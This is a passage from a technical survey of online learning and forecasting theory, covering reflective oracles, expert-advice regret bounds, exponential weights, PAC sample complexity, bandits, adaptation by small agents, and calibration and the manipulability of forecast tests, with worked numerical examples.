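Enlarging the hypothesis class to include the true environment is especially difficult when that environment contains other learners, because the class must then include how they act on their own beliefs. The most developed attempts to restore a grain of truth use reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probability that a program produces a given output, even if the program consults the oracle.

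Such an oracle can avoid contradiction by randomizing its answers. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program's own chance of outputting heads is above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program's chance of heads is exactly one half, and in that borderline case either answer is allowed. Leike and colleagues used this construction for their large class that contains its own best responses.

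*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the class contains all computable universes as well as ones with other agents of the same kind. The paper shows that the true universe can then be in the class, so the agents' forecasts converge to the truth and they can predict one another consistently. This is an advance on AIXI, whose class leaves out AIXI itself.

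The construction does not make realizability available to an ordinary program, because the agents need the oracle, which no program can compute. Without the oracle, the argument against a computable Solomonoff learner would apply to them too. The convergence result also assumes that programs with access to the oracle can describe the universe. The construction shows that embedded agents can have true hypotheses about each other without contradiction, but those hypotheses are still too large for Emmy to hold.

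### Advice for a small agent

The obvious reply to Ryabko is that a bounded agent cannot use a class large enough to contain the truth. Gelman and Shalizi similarly argue that, for statisticians, a prior over every model compatible with what they know would be "a mess we simply could not work with". Ryabko also proves only that a good prior exists, and treats finding it as a separate problem.

He does suggest a way to enlarge a class. The learner can treat whatever it cannot model as an arbitrary binary sequence, and a fair coin is a good prior over all such sequences. If the two-coin learner gave half its weight to this hypothesis, its class would in effect allow for any possible sequence. This would increase its total log loss by at most 0.693 nats.

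But a class that allows for everything guarantees very little. The best worst-case loss over all sequences of heads and tails is 0.693 nats per toss, the same as giving heads probability 0.5 every time. On the coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, the learner's old 0.75 hypothesis loses only 0.398 on average. The advice is more useful when the agent can identify which aspects of the world are unpredictable and model the rest. One of Ryabko's examples is a process that is predictable after rain and arbitrary at other times. An embedded agent may not know which aspects are unpredictable, and if it gets this wrong, its class again lacks the truth.

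So the reply defeats the hope that a class can both contain the truth and support good forecasts. It also weakens the case against small classes, because the failure in *Things Bayes can't do* requires an uncountable class. A bounded agent with a finite list of hypotheses can always stay within a constant of the best one, even if they are all false.

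## Competing with the best hypothesis in the class

A learner with a finite list of hypotheses can use their forecasts without assuming that any of them is true. In each round, every hypothesis makes a forecast, the learner makes its own, and the outcome then determines the loss of each. Researchers call this prediction with expert advice, where the hypotheses are the experts. The learner aims for low regret on every possible sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an adversary. A regret bound that holds for every sequence is an agnostic guarantee, because it assumes nothing about where the data come from. Some uncountable classes admit no such guarantee, as Ryabko showed for the stationary processes, but the theory for finite classes is nearly complete.

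### Bayes' rule under log loss

A Bayesian learner's regret against a hypothesis h never exceeds −ln P(h), whatever the evidence e. Bayes' rule also yields the exact regret:

loss of learner − loss of h = ln [ P(e | h) / P(e) ] = ln [ P(h | e) / P(h) ].

The regret against h is the logarithm of the factor by which the weight of h has grown. Since a weight cannot exceed one, this gives the bound again. In *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating*, Reid, Frongillo and Williamson (2014) interpret the bound as the extra loss due to the learner's initial guess, since it equals the KL divergence of the prior from a distribution with all its weight on the best hypothesis.

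In the two-coin example, each hypothesis starts with a weight of 0.5. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, the weights return to 0.5, and the learner's total loss equals that of each hypothesis. When one hypothesis has nearly all the weight, the learner's regret against it is close to the limit of 0.693 nats.

This limit does not cover the 0.14 nats per toss by which both hypotheses do worse than a fair-coin forecast. After 5,020 heads in 10,000 tosses, the learner has lost about 1,417 nats more than that forecast, but its regret is still below 0.693 nats.

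One remedy is to compete with averages of the hypotheses as well. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) analyses a rule that moves each weight only a fraction η of the way from its old value to its Bayesian posterior. Its regret against the best fixed mixture grows at most like the square root of the number of rounds. With two hypotheses and 10,000 tosses, η is about 0.006 and the bound is 236 nats, whereas Bayes' rule loses 1,417 nats here. A Bayesian mixture over all possible weights would reduce the bound to about 9 nats, but it needs a lot of computation when there are many hypotheses.

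### Exponential weights for bounded losses

Many tasks call for a different loss. Suppose every loss lies between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The obvious strategy, following whichever hypothesis has the smallest total loss so far, can fail badly. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two hypotheses. One has losses ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other has losses 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the second round on, the hypothesis in the lead always has a loss of 1. After 10,000 rounds, each hypothesis has a total loss of about 5,000, while a learner who followed the leader has a total loss of nearly 10,000.

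The exponential-weights algorithm, also called Hedge, changes its mind more gradually. It has three steps:

1. Give each of the N hypotheses a weight proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is its total loss so far and η is the learning rate.
2. Draw a hypothesis at random with these weights and follow it. The expected loss is the weighted average of the hypotheses' losses.
3. Observe the losses of all the hypotheses and update the weights.

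With log loss and η = 1, these weights are the Bayesian posterior for a uniform prior.

The proof of the regret bound tracks one number, W, the average of e^(−ηL) over all the hypotheses. It starts at 1. After T rounds it is at least e^(−ηL*)/N, where L* is the total loss of the best hypothesis, because that hypothesis alone contributes this much. In each round W shrinks by the factor Σ wᵢ e^(−ηℓᵢ), where wᵢ and ℓᵢ are the weight and loss of hypothesis i. By Hoeffding's inequality, this factor is at most e^(−ηh + η²/8), where h is the learner's expected loss in that round. With H for the learner's total expected loss, the two facts give

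e^(−ηL*)/N ≤ W ≤ e^(−ηH + η²T/8),

and taking logarithms gives

H − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √((T/2) ln N). For two hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, this is about 59.

No method can guarantee much lower regret. Suppose one hypothesis always guesses heads, the other always guesses tails, and a fair coin decides the outcomes. Over 10,000 tosses, every learner makes 5,000 mistakes on average. The hypothesis that turns out better makes about 40 fewer on average, by luck, so every learner has a regret at least that large on some sequence.

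The best η depends on T, which a learner may not know in advance. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) proves that setting η to √(4 ln N / t) in round t guarantees a regret of at most √(T ln N) for every T. This bound is 83, compared with 59 when T is known in advance.

### Mixability

Why does log loss allow a bound of 0.69 when other losses force one that grows like √T? The proof above splits the regret into two parts. Define the mix loss of a round as

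m = −(1/η) · ln Σ wᵢ e^(−ηℓᵢ).

For any loss, the total mix loss exceeds L* by at most (ln N)/η. The rest of the regret is how much the learner's total loss exceeds the total mix loss.

A loss is η-mixable if, for any weights on the hypotheses and any forecasts they make, there is a forecast whose loss is no greater than the mix loss whichever outcome occurs. The second part of the regret then disappears, so the regret is bounded by the constant (ln N)/η. Vovk proved this and the converse, that only mixable losses allow a constant bound. Log loss is mixable with η = 1, because its mix loss is exactly the log loss of the averaged forecast. Squared error on outcomes of 0 and 1 is mixable with η = 2, so with two hypotheses the regret is at most 0.35.

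Absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, is not mixable. Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses forecast 0 and 1. Their mix loss is about ½ − η/8 for small η, whichever outcome occurs. A learner who forecasts p loses p on one outcome and 1 − p on the other, so an opponent can always make it lose at least ½. Over T rounds, this gap of about η/8 per round adds up to the second term in the exponential-weights bound. Lowering η reduces that term but raises the first term, (ln N)/η, and with the best choice of η the bound grows like √T.

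*Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the exponential-weights theorem for losses between 0 and any limit, with an optimized bound proportional to that limit. The log losses of the two coins have a range of ln 3 = 1.10, so a learner who drew one hypothesis at random each round would have a bound of about 65 nats over 10,000 tosses. A learner who averaged the hypotheses' forecasts would have a bound of 0.69 nats over the same tosses.

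De Rooij and colleagues define the mixability gap as the amount by which the learner's loss exceeds the mix loss, and they point out that Safe Bayes is also designed to keep this gap small. Their algorithm, AdaHedge, sets η to ln N divided by the total gap so far. On easy data this total grows slowly, so η stays high. A second algorithm, FlipFlop, alternates between AdaHedge and following the leader. Its regret is within a constant factor of that of following the leader on any data, and it keeps AdaHedge's worst-case guarantee.

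### Learning from a sample

In many applications the learner instead receives a random sample, chooses a rule, and applies it to new cases from the same source. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) describes the two standard versions of this problem, which is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In the realizable version, some hypothesis makes no errors, and the learner should, with high probability, find a rule whose error rate is at most ε. In the agnostic version, the best hypothesis may have any error rate, and the learner should, again with high probability, find a rule whose error rate is at most ε higher.

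Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses, ε is one percentage point and the learner wants 95% confidence. In the realizable case, a single mistake rules a hypothesis out. A hypothesis with an error rate above 1% survives n examples with probability below 0.99ⁿ, so about 1,000 examples are enough to eliminate all such hypotheses. In the agnostic case, every hypothesis makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare error rates. The sampling error of each rate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and the standard calculation gives a requirement of about 212,000 examples.

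The same contrast holds for infinite classes. Their size is measured by the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The best achievable excess error is of order d/n in the realizable case and √(d/n) in the agnostic case. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), the simplest method, choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the sample, attains the optimal rate in the agnostic case but falls slightly short of it in the realizable case.

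The optimal excess error over the best hypothesis is much smaller when the class is nearly correct than when even its best hypothesis predicts poorly. If L* is the best hypothesis's error rate, this excess is of order √(L*·d/n) + d/n, which *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) attains for every fixed L*. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, this is 0.001 for L* = 0, 0.004 for L* = 0.01 and 0.023 for L* = 0.5.

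These are worst-case rates, where the data source may become harder as the sample grows. For a fixed source, learning can be faster. In a finite class, for instance, the best hypothesis has a lower error than the others by a fixed margin, so the chance of choosing a worse one falls exponentially with the sample size. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) also identifies a category of hypothesis classes in which the excess error always shrinks faster than 1/√n, but no specific faster rate holds for every source.

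Computation can be a harder obstacle than data. Kosoy and Pathak note that many natural agnostic problems are intractable even though their realizable versions are easy. One example is the class of rules that divide points in a high-dimensional space with a flat boundary. If some boundary separates the examples perfectly, linear programming finds one quickly. But Guruswami and Raghavendra proved in 2006 that if the best boundary gets 99% of the examples right, finding one that gets even 51% right is NP-hard. Daniely showed in 2016 that using other kinds of rule does not avoid the difficulty, under an assumption about the hardness of certain random equations.

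Exponential weights also take a lot of computation when the class is large. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and ln N for that class is only 69, so the regret bound is modest. But the plain algorithm has to keep a weight for every program, which no agent inside the world could do.

### Seeing only the chosen action's loss

A learner that chooses actions often sees only the outcome of the action it chose. A doctor who prescribes one drug does not learn how the patient would have responded to another. In this setting, the hypotheses are policies, each of which recommends an action or a probability for each action. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the standard algorithm, EXP4, which Auer and colleagues proposed in 2002. The learner averages the policies' recommendations and draws an action from the result. To estimate the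 losses, it divides the chosen action's loss by the probability of choosing that action and counts the other actions' losses as zero. It then assigns each policy the average of these estimates under its recommendation and uses exponential weights to update the policies' weights.

The division makes the estimates correct on average but noisy. If an action has probability 0.01 and loss 1, its estimate is 100 in one round out of a hundred and zero in the rest. Because of this noise, the bound depends on the number of actions, K. *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice* (2023) gives it as √(2TK ln N). With K = 10 actions, N = 1,000 policies and T = 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 1,175, compared with 186 for a learner who sees every action's loss.

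With T rounds, K actions and N policies, the best possible regret bound is of order √(TK ln(N/K)) when there are at least as many policies as actions. Kale proved in 2014 that a learner can achieve this bound, and *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (2025) proves that no learner can improve on it by more than a constant factor. When there are fewer policies than actions, the best possible bound is of order √(TN). These results explain why Kosoy and Pathak call the situation hopeless for large policy classes, even though N appears only inside a logarithm in EXP4's bound. If each of a million policies recommends a different action, the learner learns nothing about the others by trying one, and the bound is useless until there are more rounds than policies.

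Policies that mostly agree are easier to compare, since one action tests many of them. For fixed and known policies, *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds* replaces K, the number of actions, in the regret bound with an index of how much the policies differ. For two policies, the index is twice their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of actions. If that distance is 0.05 and there are 10 actions, the bound for 10,000 rounds falls from 372 to 37.

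All these bounds compare losses in the rounds that actually occurred, and they ignore how the environment might have reacted to a different policy.

### Comparators that change

A learner can also have low regret because no single hypothesis predicts well for long. Suppose the two-coin learner faces a coin that lands heads with probability 0.75 for 5,000 tosses and 0.25 for the next 5,000. When the probability changes, the odds in favor of the 0.75 hypothesis are about 3²⁵⁰⁰ to one, and updating by Bayes' rule takes most of the remaining tosses to undo them. Over the second 5,000 tosses, the learner loses about 2,750 nats more than the 0.25 hypothesis does. Its regret against either hypothesis over the whole sequence is still below 0.693 nats.

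Herbster and Warmuth's fixed-share algorithm, from 1998, competes with sequences of hypotheses. After each Bayesian update, every hypothesis gives up a share α of its weight, which the learner divides equally among the others. This amounts to Bayes' rule on a class whose members switch hypotheses with probability α in each round. Under log loss, the regret against any sequence with s switches is at most

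ln N + s · ln[(N − 1)/α] + (T − 1 − s) · ln[1/(1 − α)].

With α = 0.0001, the two-coin learner's bound for one switch in 10,000 tosses is 10.9 nats. This is only 1 nat more than the bound from a uniform prior over the roughly 20,000 ways to choose a starting hypothesis and a time to switch, which is ln 20,000 = 9.9 nats. The learner also stores only two weights. The lower weight never falls much below 0.0001, so after the change the hypothesis with that weight overtakes the other within about 17 tosses.

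For a fair coin, the best share α is 0.5. The weights then return to one half after every toss, so the forecast is always 0.5, which is correct. But the learner no longer learns from the tosses, so on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 it would lose 0.368 nats per toss relative to forecasting the true probability, compared with 0.0725 for Bayes' rule. Choosing α means guessing how quickly the world changes.

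### Small agents in big worlds

Even a world with fixed laws can seem to change if the agent is too small to remember it. Javed and Sutton, who set out the big world hypothesis in 2024, conclude that an agent much smaller than its environment should keep adapting instead of looking for one final solution.

Suppose an agent repeatedly walks a corridor of a million rooms, each containing a coin that it tosses 1,000 times per visit. Half the coins, in no particular order, have a 0.25 chance of heads, and the rest have a 0.75 chance. With enough memory, the agent would eventually learn every coin's bias. If it can store only a couple of numbers, its best fixed forecast is 0.5, which loses 0.131 nats per toss relative to a forecaster that knows each coin's bias. With fixed share and α = 0.001, it relearns the bias in each room and loses at most about 0.008 nats per toss. The agent with little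 memory therefore does far better if it keeps adapting, even though the coins never change.

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) make this precise in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*. An agent's capacity is the most information its internal state can hold about its history. An environment is non-stationary for an agent if new observations keep containing information about the future that the agent's state lacks. The corridor is non-stationary for the small agent but eventually becomes stationary for one with unlimited memory.

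The agent's long-run average extra log loss is provably the sum of two terms, forgetting and implasticity. Forgetting is the loss of stored information that would have been useful later, such as the bias of a room the agent will revisit. Implasticity is the failure to take in useful information from a new observation. An agent that stops learning in an environment that is non-stationary for it always suffers from implasticity.

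A small agent has reason to keep learning indefinitely only if recent observations are more useful than old ones, as they are in the corridor. Kumar and colleagues point out that if all of the history is equally informative about the future, replacing old information with new information gains the agent nothing. For example, an agent that can store only 100 tosses of a coin whose bias never changes might as well keep the first 100.

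They also want test environments in which extra capacity always helps, with the lowest achievable error falling as a power of capacity. The corridor does not qualify, because the agent's error reaches zero once it can remember every room. Their candidate is Rule 110, a row of cells that follows a simple local rule and can carry out any computation. When they trained neural networks to predict part of the row, the error fell roughly as a power of the network's depth.

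Lewandowski and colleagues object that an explicit capacity limit is arbitrary and hard to measure. Their agent is limited because it runs on a finite patch of its world, and they give it a goal that rewards adaptation, called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour),

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, in the second term with the past as input. Repeating one action forever scores low because the future is simple. Random actions score low because the past does not help to predict them. Since no program can compute K, they substitute prediction errors. One copy of the agent's predictor keeps learning over the coming steps while another stays frozen, and the score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's.

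They prove that an agent with this goal is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. The second part follows almost directly from the definition, because once the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. The theorem therefore supports the big world hypothesis less than it seems to, since an agent with some other goal might lose nothing if it stopped learning.

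The experiments test whether neural networks can keep up this behaviour when the agent observes only its own actions. Deep networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear component, soon failed and produced actions with no predictable pattern. Deep linear networks kept producing shifting waves, which a linear predictor could follow only by continuing to learn. Adding depth to the linear networks raised their scores considerably, while adding width helped only slightly. The predictor was linear in every run, which may have favoured the linear networks.

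## Calibrated forecasts against any sequence of outcomes

A regret bound compares a learner with its own hypotheses, so it guarantees little when all of them forecast badly. Calibration compares the forecasts with the outcomes directly, and its definition involves no hypothesis about where the outcomes come from. Suppose a forecaster announces probability p on n(p) rounds, and the event happens on m(p) of them. The calibration error is

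Σ_p | m(p) − p · n(p) |.

If it rains on 40 of the 100 days with a forecast of 0.3, those days add 10 to the total calibration error. When the coin is fair, the two-coin learner usually forecasts close to 0.25 or 0.75, so its calibration error is about 0.25 per toss.

### A Bayesian's certainty

Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a Bayesian forecaster gives probability one to being calibrated in the long run. Under the forecaster's own prior, the difference between each outcome and its forecast has an expected value of zero, whatever came before, so these differences should average out over many rounds with the same forecast. The two-coin learner is certain that the coin's bias is 0.25 or 0.75, and hence that its forecasts will settle on the true frequency. It remains certain of this even when the coin is fair and its forecasts do not settle on the true frequency.

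Dawid saw "destructive implications" for coherence, the requirement that a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability. A learner that sees heads on only half the tosses for which it forecast heads with probability 0.75 has reason to lower its later forecasts. But its prior already implies a forecast after every possible record, so any correction contradicts the prior. The conflict would disappear if some prior were calibrated on every sequence.

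Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no prior gives calibrated forecasts for every sequence of outcomes. Given any prior, he describes a world where the chance of rain depends on the prior's forecast p. The chance is p + ½ if p is at most ½, and 1 − p otherwise, so the frequency of rain never equals the forecast. For example, it rains on 80% of days with a forecast of 0.3 and on 40% of days with a forecast of 0.6.

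The same problem affects every deterministic forecasting rule, Bayesian or not. An opponent who always picks the outcome with the lower forecast probability (heads if there is a tie) makes every forecast miss by at least 0.5. Against this opponent, the two-coin learner's forecast probability of heads alternates between 0.5, which is always followed by heads, and 0.625, which is always followed by tails.

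### Randomizing

Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but has to choose the outcome without seeing the current draw. If the forecaster draws 0.49 or 0.51 with equal chance, the opponent cannot match rain to the low forecast and sunshine to the high one. If it rains on about half the days, both forecasts are nearly right. If it rains more often, the forecaster starts drawing higher values.

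Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected the paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true". In his own short proof, which dates from 1995, the forecaster uses only the N values 1/(2N), 3/(2N), …, (2N − 1)/(2N) for T rounds.

1. Suppose the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, and therefore the chance of rain each day. It announces the allowed value nearest to that chance. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) per round to the error.
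2. The rest of the error is luck. Over n days with the same forecast, the number of rainy days typically differs from its expected value by at most ½√n. Across all N values, this adds at most ½√(NT) in total.
3. So for every strategy of the opponent, the forecaster has a reply with an expected error of at most T/(2N) + ½√(NT).
4. The game has finitely many rounds and moves. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that a single randomized strategy achieves this bound against every opponent.

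The last step reverses the order of the quantifiers, which is valid here because the game is finite and the players may randomize. The reversal is not valid in general since, as Hart notes, every child has a mother but no woman is the mother of all children.

A finer grid reduces the rounding error but leaves fewer rounds for each value, which increases the error due to luck. The best N is of order T^(1/3), which makes the total error of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, N = 100 gives a bound of 5,000 + 5,000 = 10,000, or 1% per round.

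With N = 2, the allowed values are 0.25 and 0.75, the biases of the two coins. Both are wrong by 0.25 on a fair coin, so no method of choosing between them helps. With N = 100, the 1% bound holds after a million tosses of any coin, whether it is fair or lands heads 90% of the time. The forecaster can do this because it may announce values that no average of the two hypotheses produces.

Hart's proof shows that a strategy exists but does not construct one. Foster gave an efficient method in 1999. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) describes the error of Foster's method as the same trade-off, of order √(mT) + T/m for m forecast values.

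### How low the error can go

Even a fair coin forces an error of order √T. For more than two decades nobody knew whether a forecaster could improve on T^(2/3). Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, proved that it can, using a method that relies on deliberately wrong forecasts. Suppose it has rained on more than 60% of the days with a forecast of 0.6. On a later day when the chance of rain is 0.5, the forecaster says 0.6 again, and the new error offsets the old one. If it has rained on fewer than 60% of those days, the forecaster can instead repeat 0.6 on a day when the chance of rain is higher.

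Dagan and colleagues model these repairs as a game on a row of n cells, which represent ranges of probability. In each round, one player points to an empty cell. The other may erase minus signs to its left and plus signs to its right, then puts a plus or a minus in the cell. The signs left after n rounds correspond to errors that the forecaster never repaired. The second player can keep the number of remaining signs to order n^(1−ε) for some positive ε, which lets a forecaster achieve a calibration error of order T^(2/3 − ε/18). An opponent who fixes the entire sequence in advance can still force an error of order T^0.54389.

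Dagan and colleagues did not give a value for ε. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first explicit exponent below two thirds, 0.662942288. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, this lowers the upper bound on the error from 10,000 to about 9,500, while the lower bound is about 1,800. The improvement matters mainly because it shows that T^(2/3) is not the best achievable rate.

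Both proofs use the minimax theorem, so neither gives an efficient procedure. Zhang gives one, which feeds estimated probabilities into the procedure of Dagan and colleagues and corrects for the errors in the estimates. Its computation is polynomial, growing like T^(7/2) log T, but a million rounds would still take roughly 10²² steps, again ignoring constants.

With d possible outcomes, older methods need about (1/ε)^d rounds to bring the error down to ε per round, which grows exponentially with d. The method in Peng (2025), *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, needs about d^(1/ε²). For 100 outcomes and ε = 0.5, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 10⁸ rounds instead of 10³⁰. For ε = 0.1, however, the new method needs 10²⁰⁰ rounds and the older ones 10¹⁰⁰, so it helps only when a coarse error is acceptable. Peng also proves that the number of rounds must grow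 at least roughly like d^(log(1/ε)), which is far below d^(1/ε²) when ε is small.

Each day, Peng's method picks at random one of about ln(d)/ε² forecasters. Each forecaster announces the frequencies of the outcomes over a recent stretch, with a different length for each forecaster. If the frequencies over a long stretch are a poor forecast, the outcomes must differ between parts of that stretch, so they are more predictable within each part than over the whole. The uncertainty cannot keep falling each time the stretches get shorter, so most of the forecasters must do well.

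### Smooth calibration

The ordinary calibration error treats 0.5 and 0.5001 as unrelated forecasts. If half of T outcomes are heads, a forecaster who always says 0.5 has no error. Changing each forecast by a different tiny amount raises the error to about T/2, because each forecast then occurs only once and misses its outcome by about 1/2.

The smooth calibration error avoids this. It is the largest value of

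Σ_t f(p_t) · (y_t − p_t)

over all functions f with values between −1 and 1 and no slope steeper than 1, where y_t is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Nearby forecasts get similar weights, so their errors can cancel. A deterministic forecaster can now succeed, because the opponent who defeated such forecasters relied on a sharp change at one half. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, cite a deterministic method whose forecasts always lie within a total distance of 2√T + 1 of a perfectly calibrated sequence. For a million rounds, that is an average change of 0.2 percentage points per forecast.

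Ji and Gu prove that no method can guarantee a smooth error of lower order than √T. Their proof needs more than a fair coin, because a forecaster facing one can offset past errors with slightly biased forecasts and keep the smooth error far below √T. They use an opponent that sets the chance of rain so that these corrections themselves add to the smooth error. Let S be the number of rainy days so far minus the sum of the forecasts. As long as S stays between −√T/3 and √T/3, it rains with probability ½ + 3S/(4√T).

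When S is positive, the forecaster can lower it in expectation only by forecasting above this probability, which is above one half. High forecasts then tend to be too high and low ones too low, and the function f(p) = ½ − p measures this. If the forecaster instead lets S reach the limit, the opponent repeats one outcome from then on so that S cannot shrink. The expected error is at least 0.058√T in every case. The proof is new, but if it is correct, it settles the rate for smooth calibration.

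### Defensive forecasting

*Defensive forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) proposed a direct way to construct calibrated forecasts for any sequence of outcomes, by choosing each forecast so that it corrects past errors whatever happens next. However, *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits Levin with essentially introducing the deterministic version. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) derives several algorithms from the same idea.

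Let e_s = y_s − p_s be the error in round s, and let k(p, q) = 1 − |p − q| measure how close two forecasts are. The forecaster tries to keep the following sum small:

Q = Σ_s Σ_t k(p_s, p_t) · e_s · e_t

Q is large when similar forecasts have errors in the same direction. If Q is at most T, the smooth calibration error is at most about 1.6√T. A new round with forecast p and outcome y adds

2(y − p) · S(p) + (y − p)², with S(p) = Σ_s k(p, p_s) · e_s

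summed over the past rounds. The squared term is at most 1. The forecaster can prevent the other term from being positive:

1. If S(1) ≥ 0, forecast 1. Then y − p cannot be positive.
2. Otherwise, if S(0) ≤ 0, forecast 0. Then y − p cannot be negative.
3. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1. It is continuous, so it equals zero somewhere in between. Find that point by repeatedly halving the interval, and forecast it.

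So Q grows by at most 1 per round. Perdomo and Recht use a different measure of closeness, due to Vovk, and get a similar bound. A forecaster who starts at 0.5 and sees heads, tails and heads announces 1, then 0.5, then 0.75, using a calculation that makes no reference to a coin.

These forecasts can be very poor by other standards. The forecast of 1 after a single head has infinite log loss if the next toss lands tails. Perdomo and Recht also consider the simpler goal of making the average forecast match the average outcome, which amounts to setting k(p, q) = 1 for every pair. With ties resolved suitably, the forecaster then repeats the previous outcome. This is nearly optimal for that goal, but on a fair coin it confidently predicts the wrong outcome half the time.

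### Passing without knowledge

The forecasters in these proofs know nothing about the weather, so calibration cannot distinguish a good meteorologist from someone who only pretends to be one. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that many other tests have the same problem. Suppose a test passes or fails a forecaster after T rounds, and anyone who announces the true probabilities passes with 95% probability, whatever those probabilities are. This requirement protects honest experts, but it also means that the forecaster can answer any strategy of the opponent by announcing the true probabilities. By the minimax theorem, one randomized strategy then passes with at least 95% probability on every sequence.

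Shmaya proved that an ignorant forecaster can likewise pass every Borel test that depends only on the forecasts and the outcomes. Borel tests include practically any test one could describe, even one that uses infinitely many rounds.

Informed forecasters can also exploit the calibration test. In an example from Dagan and colleagues, it rains every day in the first half of a period and never in the second. Forecasting 100% in the first half and 0% in the second is perfectly calibrated, and so is forecasting 50% every day. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies a forecaster with their own interests, who can pass the test with either truthful or coarse forecasts.

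An agent that forecasts only for itself has nobody to deceive, so part of the objection doesn't apply to it. But its calibration is still no evidence that it has learned anything about the world.

### Harder tests and other uses

One reply is to require more predictions from the forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, point out that some tests defeat ignorant forecasters, but only by using predictions contingent on data that nobody has seen yet. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test that never becomes easy for ignorant forecasters to fool. A complete theory of 20 days of weather contains about a million forecasts, one for each possible history, so a small agent could supply it only as a compact rule.

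Another reply restricts what the truth may be. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) assumes that the order of the outcomes does not affect their probability, as with a coin of unknown but fixed bias. This allows, for example, a simple test that passes a forecaster only if the forecasts and the observed frequency of heads converge to the same number. Someone who knows the true process passes with probability one, but nobody passes if the frequency never converges, so no strategy passes on every sequence. This approach requires an assumption about the source, which calibration was supposed to make unnecessary.

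Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, rely on limits of computation instead. They describe a linear-time test and a source of outcomes for which an ignorant forecaster can fool the test only by solving computationally hard problems. This reply suits bounded agents well, but it shows only that some tests are hard to fool, and the ordinary calibration test is still easy to fool.

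Tests are also more informative when there are several forecasters, as in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019). If one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, the other has at most an e^(−K) chance of achieving a total log loss at least K nats lower. This holds for the same reason that hypercompression is rare when the model is true. If neither forecaster knows the true probabilities, the comparison only shows which one did better.

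Another reply is that calibration is useful even if it doesn't prove expertise. Suppose someone carries an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 30%. They need the forecasts to be right on average over the days they carry it, and also over the days they don't. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that if forecasts meet this condition for every available action, acting on them as if they were true gives the best worst-case expected payoff. The agent also gets, on average, the payoff it expects. That payoff can still be low, because uninformative forecasts can meet the condition too.

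Calibration can also improve a forecaster that already has some information. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, show how to turn any forecaster's predictions into calibrated ones whose average squared error is lower by the part due to miscalibration, up to a small term. On a fair coin, the two-coin learner's average squared error is about 0.3125, of which 0.0625 is due to miscalibration. Replacing each of its forecasts with the frequency of heads after similar earlier forecasts reduces the error to about 0.25, the same as always forecasting 0.5. On the coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, the same replacement changes the forecast from 0.75 to 0.9.

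This repair gives up coherence, as Dawid said it must, and it removes only errors that appear when forecasts are grouped by value. If heads and tails strictly alternate, someone who always gives heads a probability of 0.5 is already calibrated. Detecting the pattern these forecasts miss requires a test that uses other information, such as the previous toss.

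## Forecasts that no test in a given class can refute

A constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated on an alternating sequence of heads and tails, but a test that compares each toss with the previous one easily refutes it. Every toss differs from the one before, whereas only about half would if the forecast were right.

A forecaster can therefore aim to pass every test in a chosen class. The true probabilities always pass, and if the tests have limited power, much simpler forecasts may pass too. This makes the aim attractive for a reasoner too small to represent the true probabilities.

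### Real and simulated outcomes

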